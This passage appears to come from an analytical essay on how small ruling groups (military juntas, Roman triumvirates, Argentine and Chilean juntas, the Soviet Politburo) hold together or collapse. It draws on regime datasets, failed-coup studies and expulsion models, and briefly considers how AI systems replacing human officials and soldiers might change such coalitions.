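The averages hide large differences between types of regime. The closest match in the data to the five generals is a military regime, which in this classification means one where the ruling officer has to consult other senior officers who can restrain him. Military rulers had a 16 to 20 per cent chance of being ousted in any given year, depending on which data on leaders is used, and their regimes had about a 13 per cent chance of collapsing. At that rate, half the regimes would be gone within five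 years. In monarchies, the annual figures were about 5 per cent for rulers and 2 per cent for regimes, so it would take 34 years for half the regimes to collapse.

Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, report that other officers carry out most of the ousters in military regimes, and that these regimes do not last as long as democracies or any other kind of autocracy, even though armies have weapons and a tradition of obedience. They argue that officers often care more about keeping the army united than about governing. If a quarrel over policy threatens to split the army, officers can hold an election and return to the barracks. Regimes whose military founders later created a civilian party have lasted three times as long on average as those without one, though the founders who built a party may have been stronger to begin with.

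Single-party regimes, which the dataset calls dominant-party regimes, replace their leaders somewhat more often than monarchies do, but usually survive the change. In *personalist* regimes, where one man controls policy and appointments, leaders are ousted about as often as regimes fail, because the regime seldom outlives the ruler. The table combines figures from the two works.

| Type of regime | Collapses that involved force | Collapses followed by democracy | Ousted leaders exiled, imprisoned or killed |
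|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 43% | 62% | Between the other two types |
| Dominant-party | 64% | Under 45% | 37% |
| Personalist | Over 90% | 36% | 69% |

The figures for regimes ended by force appear to include coups as well as uprisings, insurgencies and invasions, so they don't show how many regimes were overthrown by insiders. But they do show that collective military rule often ends by negotiation, while personal rule almost never does. A junta member who gives up power can still be a general, whereas a personal ruler usually has no organisation that could protect him afterwards or enforce a promise of immunity.

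Whether factional conflict destroys an autocracy or only changes who runs it therefore depends a good deal on what would remain without the ruler. A party with thousands of officials can survive losing its leader, but a ruling group of three people who have dismissed their officials and officers might leave very little behind, unless the AI systems that replaced those people would serve whoever took power next.

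Losing power irregularly is also dangerous. In Archigos, 93 per cent of leaders who left office in the regular way went unpunished in the following year, compared with 19 per cent of those who left irregularly. Of the irregular group, 43 per cent went into exile, 18 per cent were imprisoned and 20 per cent were killed. Goemans and colleagues also found that leaders who took power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly. If the pattern held, a group that seized power in an AI-assisted coup would face this higher risk.

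### Measuring personal rule

Classifying a whole regime as one type hides any change within it. For example, a junta's members may start as equals and later come under the control of one man. Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore developed a score of the ruler's personal power that can rise or fall while he stays in office. To calculate it, researchers answer eight questions about each year of a dictatorship, four about the security forces and four about the ruling party.

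| Security forces | Ruling party and high office |
|---|---|
| Does the dictator personally control the security apparatus? | Does he alone control appointments to high office? |
| Has he created a paramilitary force or guard loyal only to him? | Has he created a party to support him? |
| Does he promote officers for loyalty, for instance from his own tribe or region? | Does he alone choose the party's executive committee? |
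| Does he arrest or kill officers from other groups without trial? | Is that committee missing, or does it approve whatever he wants? |

Nobody can observe a dictator's personal power directly, so a statistical model estimates it from the pattern of answers. The model gives more weight to the questions that best distinguish strong personal rulers from weak ones, and it produces a score from 0 (no personal rule) to 1 (the maximum).

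The score helps track a single dictator, but it measures his control over institutions, not the number of people he needs. Other measures have the same problem. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compare six measures of personal rule in a study of economic growth. They define personalist rule as the concentration of power in an individual or a small elite, which puts a lone dictator and a ruling trio in the same category. For most of the measures, they also had to choose a cut-off between personalist and other autocracies, and the underlying scores have no natural one.

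Such choices can change the results. When Blattman and colleagues tested whether autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, they found a statistically significant difference using five of eight published lists of autocracies. Counts of military rule also depend on the definition. One dataset includes any autocrat who has ever served in the armed forces, except for service in the Second World War, and finds 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008. Geddes, Wright and Frantz count mainly collective rule by officers and find 575. The gap suggests that when an officer rules, his fellow officers often can't restrain him. Tullock expected roughly this of juntas, but the gap does not show how many of the ruling officers had once belonged to a junta and got rid of its other members.

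### What happens after a failed coup

In Svolik's model, a dictator escapes his allies' control through small encroachments that they cannot see clearly. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, point out that many of the important steps are impossible to hide. The other generals will notice if the president founds a new guards regiment or gives every senior command to his cousins. He therefore needs to act when they are unable or unwilling to respond, and a failed coup may give him that chance.

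About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed. A dictator who survives one learns that he has enemies inside the government, and he can identify them more easily because officials and officers have to choose sides during the coup. He can then arrest the plotters. The insiders who stayed out have learned that a rival faction could have replaced them, so they may accept a stronger ruler as protection. A failed coup can also show that the dictator is stronger than people thought, although Timoneda and colleagues acknowledge that many coups fail through incompetence or bad luck and don't show this.

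Libya illustrates the sequence. Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969 as chairman of a Revolutionary Command Council of 12 officers. By 1974 he had given up the premiership and his other administrative duties, and his influence seemed to be declining. In 1975 some council members organised a coup, which failed. Gaddafi cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977, and began to fill sensitive security posts with men from his tribe. His score for personal rule rose by 62 per cent.

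To find out whether this was typical, Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, a sample that included 139 failed coups. The average dictator's score rose by 0.06 in a year when he survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without one.

That comparison alone proves little, since the dictators who face coups may differ from those who don't. A second comparison uses each dictator's own scores from the three years before and after a failed coup, adjusting for military spending, oil income, national income and growth. Permanent differences between dictators, such as ambition or a privileged background, therefore don't affect the result. The score was about 0.07 higher after the coup. A separate model of the timing predicts a slight decline before the coup, then a rise from 0.37 to 0.50 within two years.

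A dictator's score might still have risen at that time for some other reason, so Timoneda and colleagues built an artificial comparison group, using a method called *synthetic control*. They took 23 dictators who survived a coup attempt and 39 who fell to the first attempt against them. They reasoned that both groups faced a similar danger, because luck partly decides whether a coup succeeds. They then weighted the 39 to match the survivors' scores before the failed coup. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' average score was 0.06 higher than the comparison group's.

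They also ran placebo tests on failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil war, which should have no effect if the theory is right. Both are violent and might serve as an excuse for a crackdown, but they usually come from outside the regime and reveal much less about who inside it is disloyal. Neither produced a strong short-term increase in personal rule.

Two of the study's own case histories weaken its argument, because the dictator had begun to concentrate power before the coup. Houari Boumédiène of Algeria stopped convening his ruling council in June 1967 and dismissed or reassigned five of its members that December, four days before the army commander moved against him. President Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone was already purging officers from a rival ethnic group when they tried to overthrow him in 1971. In such cases the coup may have been a late attempt to stop the dictator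 from concentrating power further. Timoneda and colleagues answer that average scores were not rising before failed coups, and that future coups do not predict present scores. However, the scores are annual, so they can easily miss changes in the last few months before a coup.

Luck may also play a smaller part in whether coups fail than the method assumes. If strong rulers are better at defeating coups and would have taken more power anyway, the comparison exaggerates the effect. The measure of power is also partly circular, because one of its eight questions is about purges, so arresting the plotters raises a dictator's score. Timoneda and colleagues removed that question and found a smaller but still significant increase in control over the security forces. The increase in control over the party was not statistically significant.

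Over a dictator's whole career, the effect is smaller and much less certain. Some scholars have argued that failed coups encourage democracy because a frightened ruler may make concessions. A later review of African cases found that this apparent link to democracy may come from misclassified events. Timoneda and colleagues think concessions would be unwise for the ruler because they would make the next plot easier to organise.

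For a small ruling group, the short-term result is probably the important one, because even a failed coup can end collective rule. If one of the five generals attempts a coup and fails, the president may lose one enemy and gain control over the others. That risk should discourage plots, but it also gives every general an interest in whether his colleagues' plots succeed.

### Succession

Svolik observes that dictators who have escaped their allies' control usually leave office for reasons unrelated to those allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Gaddafi. Defeating his allies is a success for the ruler, but for everyone else it may only postpone the struggle for power until he dies or is removed.

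The regime data give some support to this idea. Geddes and colleagues find that power passes to a successor within the regime less often in personalist regimes than in other autocracies, though it did pass from François Duvalier of Haiti to his son. A regime survives a change of leader more easily when a wider organisation controls the appointment. Iran's clerical regime, for example, replaced its first Supreme Leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, with Ali Khamenei and kept the same basic rules about who could hold power.

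Preparing for a succession can itself cause conflict. Hafez al-Asad of Syria groomed his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him, but Basil died in a car accident in 1994. Asad then recalled his younger son Bashar from London, where he was training as an eye doctor, and spent his last years purging people who might challenge Bashar. He also assembled a coalition of old comrades, businessmen and party officials to support Bashar, who took office in 2000 without a coup.

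Hereditary monarchies have the lowest rates of both ouster and collapse in these data, and a fixed rule of inheritance is a plausible reason. If everyone knows who will be king, a courtier gains less by backing somebody else, and the heir can expect the throne if he waits. Royal families that depose a monarch seldom arrest or kill him, so he has less reason to fight to the end.

The comparison is not a fair test of inheritance, though. Many monarchies fell in the first decades after the Second World War, and the survivors were presumably more stable. Surviving monarchies also differ from other autocracies in wealth, age and the size of the ruling family. Inheritance works partly because people accept it as legitimate. Three commanders who had recently seized a country could write a rule of succession, but it would lack several centuries of precedent.

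### What the counts cannot show

All of these datasets track the leader, so they miss much of the conflict around him. Suppose the president expels the other four generals one at a time and then dies in office. The datasets would record only a natural death, though four of the five original rulers had lost power. The expulsion models predict this kind of purge, so a low rate of leader removal can't refute them. Plots that the police break up early may leave no public record, and a resignation under threat can look like an ordinary retirement.

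Long-serving rulers are also a selected group. If half of all new dictators had a constant 30 per cent chance of losing power each year and the other half had a constant 5 per cent chance, the average risk in the first year would be 17.5 per cent. After five years most of the vulnerable rulers would be gone, and the average risk among the rest would be about 9.5 per cent. The average would have almost halved without any ruler becoming safer. Svolik's model and the evidence on failed coups both suggest that some dictators do become safer. But a new ruling group can infer little about its own prospects from the long careers of those who survived.

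The figures also can't isolate the effect of the group's size. Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by which interests the leadership represents and how far it can restrain the dictator, and note that a military regime and a personalist one might have winning coalitions of the same relative size. The contrast between fragile juntas and durable parties may therefore have more to do with guns, discipline and the option of returning to barracks than with the number of rulers. Nobody has a large enough sample of states with exactly two, three or five rulers to test the effect of size statistically.

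Every ruler in the data depended on human supporters. Timoneda and colleagues report that serving members of the security forces took part in more than 96 per cent of coup attempts since 1946. If obedient machines had held those jobs, very few of the plots could have gone ahead in the same form. Some plotters might have given up and others might have tried to gain control of the machines, but historical data cannot show how many would have done each.

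## Roman triumvirates and the juntas of Argentina and Chile

Histories of individual ruling groups can fill in some of what the datasets leave out, such as who commanded which troops and who agreed to get rid of whom. Groups of three men twice dominated Rome in the last decades of the Republic, and committees of military commanders governed Argentina and Chile in the 1970s and 1980s. Both Roman groups broke up in wars that left one man in charge. Neither junta ended that way, although people often remember the Chilean junta as ending in one-man rule.

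### Caesar, Pompey and Crassus

The First Triumvirate began around the end of 60 BC as a secret bargain among three politicians whom the Senate was obstructing. Pompey, Rome's most successful general, needed land for his veterans and approval for the settlements he had made in the eastern provinces. Crassus, who was very rich, wanted relief for allies who had bid too much for the right to collect taxes in Asia. Julius Caesar wanted the consulship, the highest annual office, and then a province with an army. Caesar became consul in 59 BC and pushed through what all three wanted, including a five-year command for himself in Gaul. Pompey married Caesar's daughter, Julia.

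According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, Caesar, Pompey and Crassus agreed that nothing should happen in politics that displeased any of them. Each man therefore had a veto, but only his usefulness to the other two protected it. Caesar soon had a large army, Pompey had veterans who might rally to him, and Crassus had money.

By 56 BC Pompey and Crassus were quarrelling, and Caesar's enemies hoped to take Gaul away from him. The three renewed their bargain at Luca in northern Italy. Pompey and Crassus became consuls for 55 BC, and a law then gave Pompey a five-year command in Spain and Crassus one in Syria. Caesar got another five years in Gaul. All three now had legions they could use to defend their share or attack a partner.

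Julia died in 54 BC, and Crassus died the next year after the Parthians destroyed his army near Carrhae. The expulsion model predicts that the stronger survivor will then expel the weaker. Caesar and Pompey did go to war, but only in January 49 BC, three and a half years later. They fell out over whether Caesar could keep his army until he had won a second consulship. In December 50 BC the Senate voted 370 to 22 that both men should give up their commands. One of the consuls ignored the vote and asked Pompey to defend the state against Caesar. Neither general could safely disarm unless he was sure that the other would, so this was an almost pure commitment problem.

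Early in 49 BC Pompey's side had about 15 legions and Caesar's had ten. With those numbers, the formula that Polborn and Polborn use for uncertain fights gives Caesar a 31 per cent chance of winning when α is 2. He attacked anyway and won, partly because most of Pompey's best troops were in Spain. Even a poor chance may have looked acceptable to him because his opponents' peace terms required him to give up his army. The models assume instead that each ruler keeps his present share if there is peace.

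Ancient writers thought that Crassus had kept Caesar and Pompey from fighting each other. He may have, but the long delay between his death and the civil war suggests that his death only made war easier to start. The triumvirs had never ruled alone. The Senate, the courts and the popular assemblies still functioned, and after Crassus died Pompey found new allies among Caesar's enemies in the Senate, which he could not have done if he and Caesar had held all the power.

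### Octavian, Antony and Lepidus

After Caesar's murder in 44 BC, his heir Octavian, then 18, raised troops and fought for the Senate against Mark Antony, one of Caesar's chief lieutenants. Both consuls died in the campaign. Octavian took over their armies, turned on the Senate and marched on Rome. He then allied with Antony and Lepidus, another of Caesar's commanders, who governed southern Gaul and part of Spain.

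This alliance had a legal basis. The *lex Titia* of 27 November 43 BC gave the three men practically absolute power for five years, a term they later renewed. But no court or assembly could stop one triumvir from attacking another. At first they stayed united against Brutus and Cassius, two of Caesar's assassins, who controlled the eastern provinces. The triumvirs killed hundreds of political opponents and confiscated their property to pay the triumvirs' soldiers.

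When the triumvirs first divided the western provinces, Antony took most of Gaul, Lepidus kept southern Gaul and received all of Spain, and Octavian got Africa, Sicily and Sardinia. The Greek historian Appian reports that Lepidus also kept three legions to guard Italy and handed over seven others, so that Antony and Octavian could each take 20 to the war against Brutus and Cassius in the east. Antony and Octavian won at Philippi in 42 BC. With that danger gone, they took Lepidus's provinces for themselves and eventually gave him Africa instead. Antony came to control the east and Octavian most of the west.

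The last enemy in the west was Pompey's son Sextus, who held Sicily. Lepidus helped Octavian conquer the island in 36 BC and then claimed it for himself. Octavian walked into Lepidus's camp and appealed to the soldiers, who soon deserted to him. He took away Lepidus's army and his position as triumvir, but let him live under guard and remain Rome's chief priest for more than twenty years.

Octavian and Antony were now the only two rulers. By 32 BC they were at war, and Octavian won the decisive battle at Actium the following year.

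### Whether Lepidus had enough power to matter

Appian's figures for 43 BC suggest that the fall of Lepidus need not contradict the claim that groups of three can hold together. Lepidus had three legions, while Antony and Octavian had 20 each. The expulsion model predicts that Antony and Octavian would get rid of Lepidus, because their forces were equal and neither could have expelled the other once Lepidus was gone.

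If Antony had commanded 21 legions, one more than he did, the model would have predicted that all three men stayed in the coalition. Octavian would have been the weaker partner in a pair with Antony, so he would have needed Lepidus's three legions for protection. In the model, a weak third member matters whenever his force is larger than the difference between the other two members' forces.

By 36 BC, however, Lepidus had 22 legions in Sicily, according to Appian, including troops who had just surrendered to him. He lost them within days and without a major battle, because they were tired of civil war and preferred Caesar's heir. So Lepidus had too little power only if power means soldiers who will actually fight for their commander, and nobody could have counted those in advance. And if every loser can be explained as weaker than he looked, no outcome can count against the model.

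Octavian also acted without Antony, who was away in the east campaigning against Parthia. This fits the expulsion model less well than Polborn and Polborn's model, in which a ruler can start a fight without a partner's consent.

What followed fits the models more easily, because two unequal rulers remained and one destroyed the other, as had happened with Caesar and Pompey. Both pairs lasted about four years. The models neither predict this nor rule it out, because they describe the order of events and not their timing. Distance probably helped Octavian and Antony's pairing last, since a war between them meant moving whole armies across the Mediterranean.

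### Argentina, 1976–1983

On 24 March 1976 the Argentine armed forces overthrew President Isabel Perón. The commanders of the army, navy and air force, Jorge Videla, Emilio Massera and Orlando Agosti, formed a junta that stood above the president and could dismiss him. The services divided the ministries, provincial governorships and other state bodies roughly into thirds, although the army was by far the largest. Each service took part in the kidnapping and murder of suspected opponents, and the navy ran one of the worst detention centres at its mechanics' school in Buenos Aires.

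The army did not expel the other two services, although it would have if troop numbers had decided everything. In the expulsion model, a defeated ruler's power disappears with him, but in Argentina it did not. The army might have forced an admiral to retire, but another would have taken over the same ships and the same interest in the navy's third of the government. The commanders changed every few years, so the lasting members of the ruling group were the three services, and the equal division among them outlasted all the men who had arranged it.

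The services remained rivals despite their equal shares. Massera wanted the presidency, opposed much of what Videla's government did, and tried to build a political following of his own after retiring from the navy in 1978. Videla remained president until 1981 but gave up the army command, and with it his seat on the junta, to Roberto Viola, because the president and the junta members were supposed to be different men.

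Viola succeeded Videla as president in March 1981, during an economic crisis, and lasted less than nine months. Leopoldo Galtieri, who had followed Viola as army commander, led the move to replace him in December. The official reason was Viola's poor health. Galtieri became president and kept the army command, which gave him more formal power than Viola ever had.

Galtieri still needed the other services. Many historians think the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, supported him in return for a promise to take the Falkland Islands from Britain. Argentina invaded on 2 April 1982, and its garrison surrendered on 14 June. Three days later the army's generals forced Galtieri out. The army then named a retired general, Reynaldo Bignone, as president without the agreement of the navy and air force, which withdrew from the junta. They returned later that year, but by then the military was preparing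 to leave power. It held elections in October 1983 and handed over the government in December.

Argentina is a counterexample to Tullock's conjecture that juntas end in one-man rule. Seven men held the presidency in less than eight years, three of them only as stand-ins, and none escaped the control of the other commanders. But sharing power did not prevent conflict, and if the account of Galtieri's bargain with Anaya is right, it contributed to a disastrous war. Giving up power did not protect the commanders from punishment, and in 1985 a civilian court sentenced Videla and Massera to life imprisonment.

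### The Chilean junta's written rules

Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, and a junta of four commanders took power: Augusto Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the national police. The political scientist Robert Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that the commanders governed collectively and that the rules they made for one another continued to bind Pinochet, although most people think of the regime's sixteen and a half years as his dictatorship.

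Chile's commanders began by making decisions together. Cristi (1998), in *La génesis de la Constitución de 1980*, published minutes of the junta's secret meetings. Two days after the coup, the commanders approved measures ranging from the closure of Congress to a 44-hour working week. Any of them could act alone in an emergency if he told the others afterwards, and the army was to double the communication links between them. At a second meeting that day, they decided that ministers had to give the junta a choice of three candidates for each important post.

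Pinochet presided over the junta from the start, but Gustavo Cuevas (1974), in *El Estatuto Jurídico de la Junta de Gobierno*, described that position as merely symbolic at first. Cuevas was a law professor who advised the junta on legislation, so he had an interest in making its government look lawful, but his commentary explains the rules in detail. In June 1974 the commanders adopted a statute that gave Pinochet executive power and left the power to make laws and change the constitution with the whole junta. They also dropped the idea of rotating the presidency, a change that Barros examines.

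Cuevas sorted the president's powers by how far his colleagues could interfere.

| Who had to agree | Examples |
|---|---|
| The president alone | Issuing regulations, conducting foreign relations |
| The president, after hearing the other commanders | Appointing judges, pardoning individuals, deploying the armed forces |
| The president and the rest of the junta | Appointing ministers, governors and ambassadors, ratifying treaties |
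| The junta, unanimously | Passing laws, amending the constitution |

Control of the troops mattered most, and accounts differ on whether Pinochet needed the junta's agreement to deploy them. Cuevas wrote that Pinochet had to consult his colleagues but could ignore their advice. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* lists deployment among the powers that required the junta's agreement.

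Cuevas called the unanimity rule "draconian", though he thought it suited a government in which the commanders shared power. The rule gave each commander a veto over new laws. It also protected Pinochet, because once the statute had made him head of the executive, the others could not lawfully take the position back without his vote.

The rules of succession also strengthened Pinochet. The presidency belonged to whichever junta member ranked first, and any new commander joined in last place, whichever service he led. If Pinochet had died, Admiral Merino would have become president and the army's new commander would have ranked fourth, so the army had a strong reason to keep Pinochet in office.

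In December 1974 Pinochet took the title of President of the Republic. A 1976 decree exempted the junta's four commanders from the normal military retirement rules. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, this meant that a member would leave the junta only through death, resignation or permanent disability.

### The removal of General Leigh

Leigh was the most openly critical of the other commanders. In August 1975 his disagreements with Pinochet nearly became an open clash, according to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Memorandum 0767/75*, a US intelligence assessment. In 1978 he criticised the government publicly. He said he would reconsider his place on the junta if the state proved to have been involved in the murder of Orlando Letelier, an exiled former minister (Makinde, 2019).

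Pinochet dismissed the air force commander, General Gustavo Leigh, on 24 July 1978, and Merino and Mendoza signed the dismissal. Makinde adds that Pinochet removed 18 of the 20 members of the air force's general staff. The Santiago newspaper El Cronista (1978) reported that the health minister, General Fernando Matthei, took command of the air force and joined the junta the same day.

The unanimity rule did not protect Leigh, because in practice three commanders who agreed could remove the fourth. The statute did not list dismissal by colleagues among the reasons for leaving the junta, although it had a clause about doubtful cases of replacement.

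Under the models, it is unclear why Merino and Mendoza signed, since either might have been expelled next. They may have signed partly because the air force kept its seat and its veto when Pinochet replaced Leigh, so Pinochet gained a more cooperative colleague but no additional vote. No second expulsion followed. Mendoza stayed until he resigned in 1985 over a murder scandal in the police, and Merino stayed until military rule ended in 1990.

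### Was Pinochet's power personal?

Many scholars believe that Leigh's removal completed Pinochet's rise to personal rule. Barros traces this view to work by Genaro Arriagada in the 1980s. On this view, Pinochet used the army's rules on promotion and retirement to end the careers of possible rivals, the other commanders came to merely approve his decisions, and the 1980 constitution was meant to keep him in power. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights also concluded that power lay entirely with the junta and, within it, with Pinochet.

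Barros began his research with the same view but changed his mind as he read the junta's internal papers, including minutes lent to him by a retired officer. He concluded that the navy and air force commanders had successfully resisted Pinochet's attempts to combine executive and law-making power. He interprets the 1980 constitution as a compromise that settled this dispute. It left the junta's organisation unchanged, so outsiders saw only that Pinochet was staying on.

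Under the constitution's transitional rules, Pinochet had an eight-year presidential term from 1981 and gave his seat on the junta to another army general. For the next term, the commanders had to agree unanimously on a candidate or leave the choice to a majority of a wider security council, and voters would accept or reject that candidate in a plebiscite. A new constitutional court reviewed the laws implementing the constitution. In 1985 it ruled that an independent electoral tribunal had to oversee the plebiscite, which made fraud harder.

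The commanders nominated Pinochet, and he lost the vote on 5 October 1988. Matthei later said that Pinochet asked the commanders for emergency powers that night and they refused. In the chapter *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*, Barros writes that Pinochet appeared on television the next evening, back in uniform after a month in civilian clothes, and told Chileans that they had decided only who should lead the country, not whether the constitutional timetable would continue. He left the presidency on 11 March 1990.

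These events are hard to explain if the other commanders simply approved whatever Pinochet wanted. The minutes are limited evidence, since a commander who feared Pinochet might never have objected in a formal meeting. But such fear would hide disagreement, so the objections Barros did find deserve considerable weight.

The disagreement shrinks once Pinochet's personal powers are separated from those he shared with the junta. He could decide the career of every army general, and the secret police answered to him in practice. He could not change the law or extend his own term without the signatures of an admiral, an air force general and the head of the police. Leaving office may also have been less dangerous for him than for most dictators, because he remained commander of the army until 1998, which gave him some protection against prosecution in Chile.

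Barros thinks that the rules lasted because Chile's armed services had always been separate and independent. Each commander had an organisation behind him, and none could rewrite the rules alone. In an earlier article, *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001), he concludes more generally that a dictatorship does not need personal rule to last. One case can show that a durable collective dictatorship is possible, but not that it is likely. The Argentine services were separate too, and their government collapsed in less than half the time.

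### Soldiers who could change sides

All these rulers commanded people who might refuse to obey them. In 40 BC Antony and Octavian brought their armies to Brundisium, in southern Italy, and seemed ready to fight. Many soldiers on both sides had served under Caesar, and they refused to fight one another and pressed their commanders into a new agreement. Four years later, Lepidus's career ended when his soldiers defected to Octavian. Galtieri fell when his own generals abandoned him, and Pinochet could replace Leigh only because he found an air force general willing to take the job.

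Human troops therefore sometimes forced rivals to make peace, but they also made each ruler's strength uncertain, which encouraged men like Octavian to gamble. An army of obedient machines would not have deserted Lepidus, but it also would not have prevented war at Brundisium. The cases cannot show which effect would matter more.

These cases also don't show how often small ruling groups break up. The triumvirates are famous largely because they ended in civil wars that destroyed the Republic. Historians would have written much less about three rulers who shared power peacefully and then retired. Chile's junta met in private, so observers had to guess how it made decisions, and they tended to credit its most visible member. Because of such secrecy, history books may describe some ruling groups that held together as one-man dictatorships.

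## The Soviet and Chinese party leaderships

The Roman triumvirs and the South American commanders led their own troops, but few members of the Soviet Politburo did. Politburo members generally ran ministries, regional party branches or the police. A member who wanted to remove a colleague needed committee votes, allies in key posts, or help from a uniformed officer. The Chinese Communist Party borrowed most of this structure. Both parties also had a larger body, the Central Committee, which formally chose the top leaders and could in principle settle their disputes.

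### The troika and Trotsky

Lenin had his first stroke in May 1922 and lost the ability to speak in March 1923. During his illness, three members of the Politburo began to settle important questions among themselves before it met. Grigory Zinoviev ran the party in Petrograd and headed the Communist International. Lev Kamenev led the Moscow city government and usually chaired Politburo meetings. Joseph Stalin, General Secretary since April 1922, controlled appointments to party posts across the country. All three feared Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army and was the best-known leader after Lenin.

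While Trotsky was strong, Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev protected one another. Lenin had dictated a letter recommending that the party remove Stalin as General Secretary. When senior members heard it in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, Zinoviev and Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin, since his fall would have helped Trotsky.

Trotsky gave up command of the armed forces in January 1925, and the troika broke up within the year. Zinoviev and Kamenev had wanted to expel him from the party, but Stalin had refused. At the party congress that December, Stalin warned that if the party cut off one leader today, it would cut off another tomorrow and a third the day after, until nothing was left of it. This is close to the reasoning that keeps the generals together in the expulsion model, but Stalin soon did what he had warned against. With Nikolai Bukharin's support, he defeated Zinoviev and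 Kamenev at the same congress by 559 votes to 65. They allied with Trotsky in 1926, but by the end of 1927 the party had expelled all three. Stalin then turned on Bukharin, who lost his Politburo seat in 1929.

A common enemy held this small group together, as Michels would have expected, although the enemy was a member of the same committee rather than an angry population. The expulsion model explains the rest less well because it treats each ruler's power as fixed and known. Zinoviev and Kamenev saw Stalin as a useful administrator who would help them against a dangerous rival, but his power was growing with every official he appointed. Svolik's model describes this kind of gradual accumulation.

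### Forty members and seventeen executions

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), a revised version of the paper that introduced the expulsion model, counts 40 people who joined the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, including 12 non-voting members. Only 12 of the 40 survived through 1952. The Politburo itself decided to execute 17 of the other 28. Two members killed themselves, one died in prison just after his arrest, and an assassin killed another. The remaining seven presumably died of natural causes. Eleven of the 12 survivors still held high office after Stalin's death. Grigory Petrovsky was the only person to leave the Politburo during those 33 years and survive.

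Those figures fit the model's assumption that an expelled ruler loses everything. They are weaker evidence about conflict among equals, because the Politburo had almost stopped working as a committee by the time most of the victims died. According to *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2019), it met seven or eight times a month in 1930 but at most once a month in 1936, and not at all in three months of that year. Small informal groups of leaders, some of whom were not Politburo members, made decisions that went out as Politburo resolutions. The 17 executions may therefore be better evidence of Stalin's power over his colleagues than of how those colleagues would have treated one another.

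### The five-member example

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a Politburo of five to show how such a body could hold together for years and then turn on its own members. The members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, with Stalin as the 20. The total is 42, so expelling a member takes a combined power of more than 21.

Twenty has just under half the power. The other four have 22 between them and could remove him, but Ten would refuse to take part because Three, Four and Five would then expel Ten, as they do in the junta of four generals. Nobody will help Twenty expel anyone either, because he would hold more than half the power in any smaller group that included him. All five therefore stay until one of them dies.

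| Who dies | Power of the survivors | Needed to expel the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 39 | More than 19.5 | Twenty rules alone |
| Four | 38 | More than 19 | Twenty rules alone |
| Five | 37 | More than 18.5 | Twenty rules alone |
| Ten | 32 | More than 16 | Twenty rules alone |
| Twenty | 22 | More than 11 | Three, Four and Five expel Ten |

Even the weakest member is worth protecting here, since his death would allow Stalin to destroy everybody else.

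But the result depends on the weight assigned to Stalin. If the other four members' weights stay the same and he is still the strongest, the five hold together only when his weight is between 19 and 22. Above 22, he can expel all of them immediately. Below 19, a smaller group that includes him can safely expel at least one of the others. The economists chose the weights to illustrate their argument, and nobody could have measured Stalin's power that precisely. The example shows how one death might set off a purge, but it isn't historical evidence that one did.

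Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to three episodes, beginning with the terror of the late 1930s. They compare the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, which they date to 1937–38, to the loss of Five, and note that 11 current or former Politburo members died in less than a year. The chronology does not fit well. Tomsky had left the Politburo in 1930, and he shot himself in August 1936, when Zinoviev and Kamenev were already on trial for their lives. Ordzhonikidze died in February 1937. Acemoglu and colleagues also note that several of the later victims had earlier voted against Bukharin and his ally Alexei Rykov. Rulers with the foresight assumed in the model would have refused, unless refusing was already more dangerous than agreeing.

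In the second episode, Andrei Zhdanov died of a heart attack in 1948, after nine years in which no Politburo member had been executed. His rivals Georgy Malenkov and Lavrenti Beria then had his associates in the government killed. The economists concede that a struggle between two factions would explain this equally well. Their third episode, the fall of Beria, is the closest match, and historians know much more about it.

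### Stalin's death and the arrest of Beria

In October 1952 Stalin attacked two of his oldest colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, in front of the Central Committee. He also replaced the Politburo with a Presidium of 25, including many younger members whom the existing leaders had not expected. In selectorate theory's terms, he had enlarged the pool of possible replacements.

Acemoglu and colleagues write that the other leaders stood firm and blocked a trial of the two men. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a history of power struggles in the Soviet Union and China, emphasizes instead that Stalin, who historians agree meant to liquidate the older leaders, died before he could finish. In terms of the five-member example, Stalin's power was below 22 if his colleagues could still stop him, but had probably passed that point already if only a stroke stopped him.

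On 5 March 1953, while Stalin was dying, his colleagues cut the Presidium back to a small group and restored Molotov and Mikoyan to it. Malenkov became premier. Beria took charge of the interior ministry, which included the political police, and seemed the strongest of the survivors.

Lavrentiy Beria worked hard to be liked. According to *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, he freed Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of Lazar Kaganovich's dead brother, and proposed that the state build country houses for the leaders. He telephoned Nikita Khrushchev so often that Khrushchev began to wonder why. He also banned torture and proposed an end to limits on where citizens could live. His colleagues hardly disagreed with him on most policy questions, but none of this reassured them, because they thought that popular reforms would make him even stronger.

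Beria's position frightened the other leaders. The police held files on each leader's part in Stalin's repressions, and the leaders believed that Beria was listening to their conversations. Some of their suspicions may have been wrong. Beria denied the eavesdropping, and according to the history, there is no reliable evidence that he was planning a coup. Molotov later called that accusation foolishness, but added, "He was dangerous. And we could not take a risk." An official who ran an AI system that read every minister's messages would probably alarm the other ministers for the same reason, whatever his intentions.

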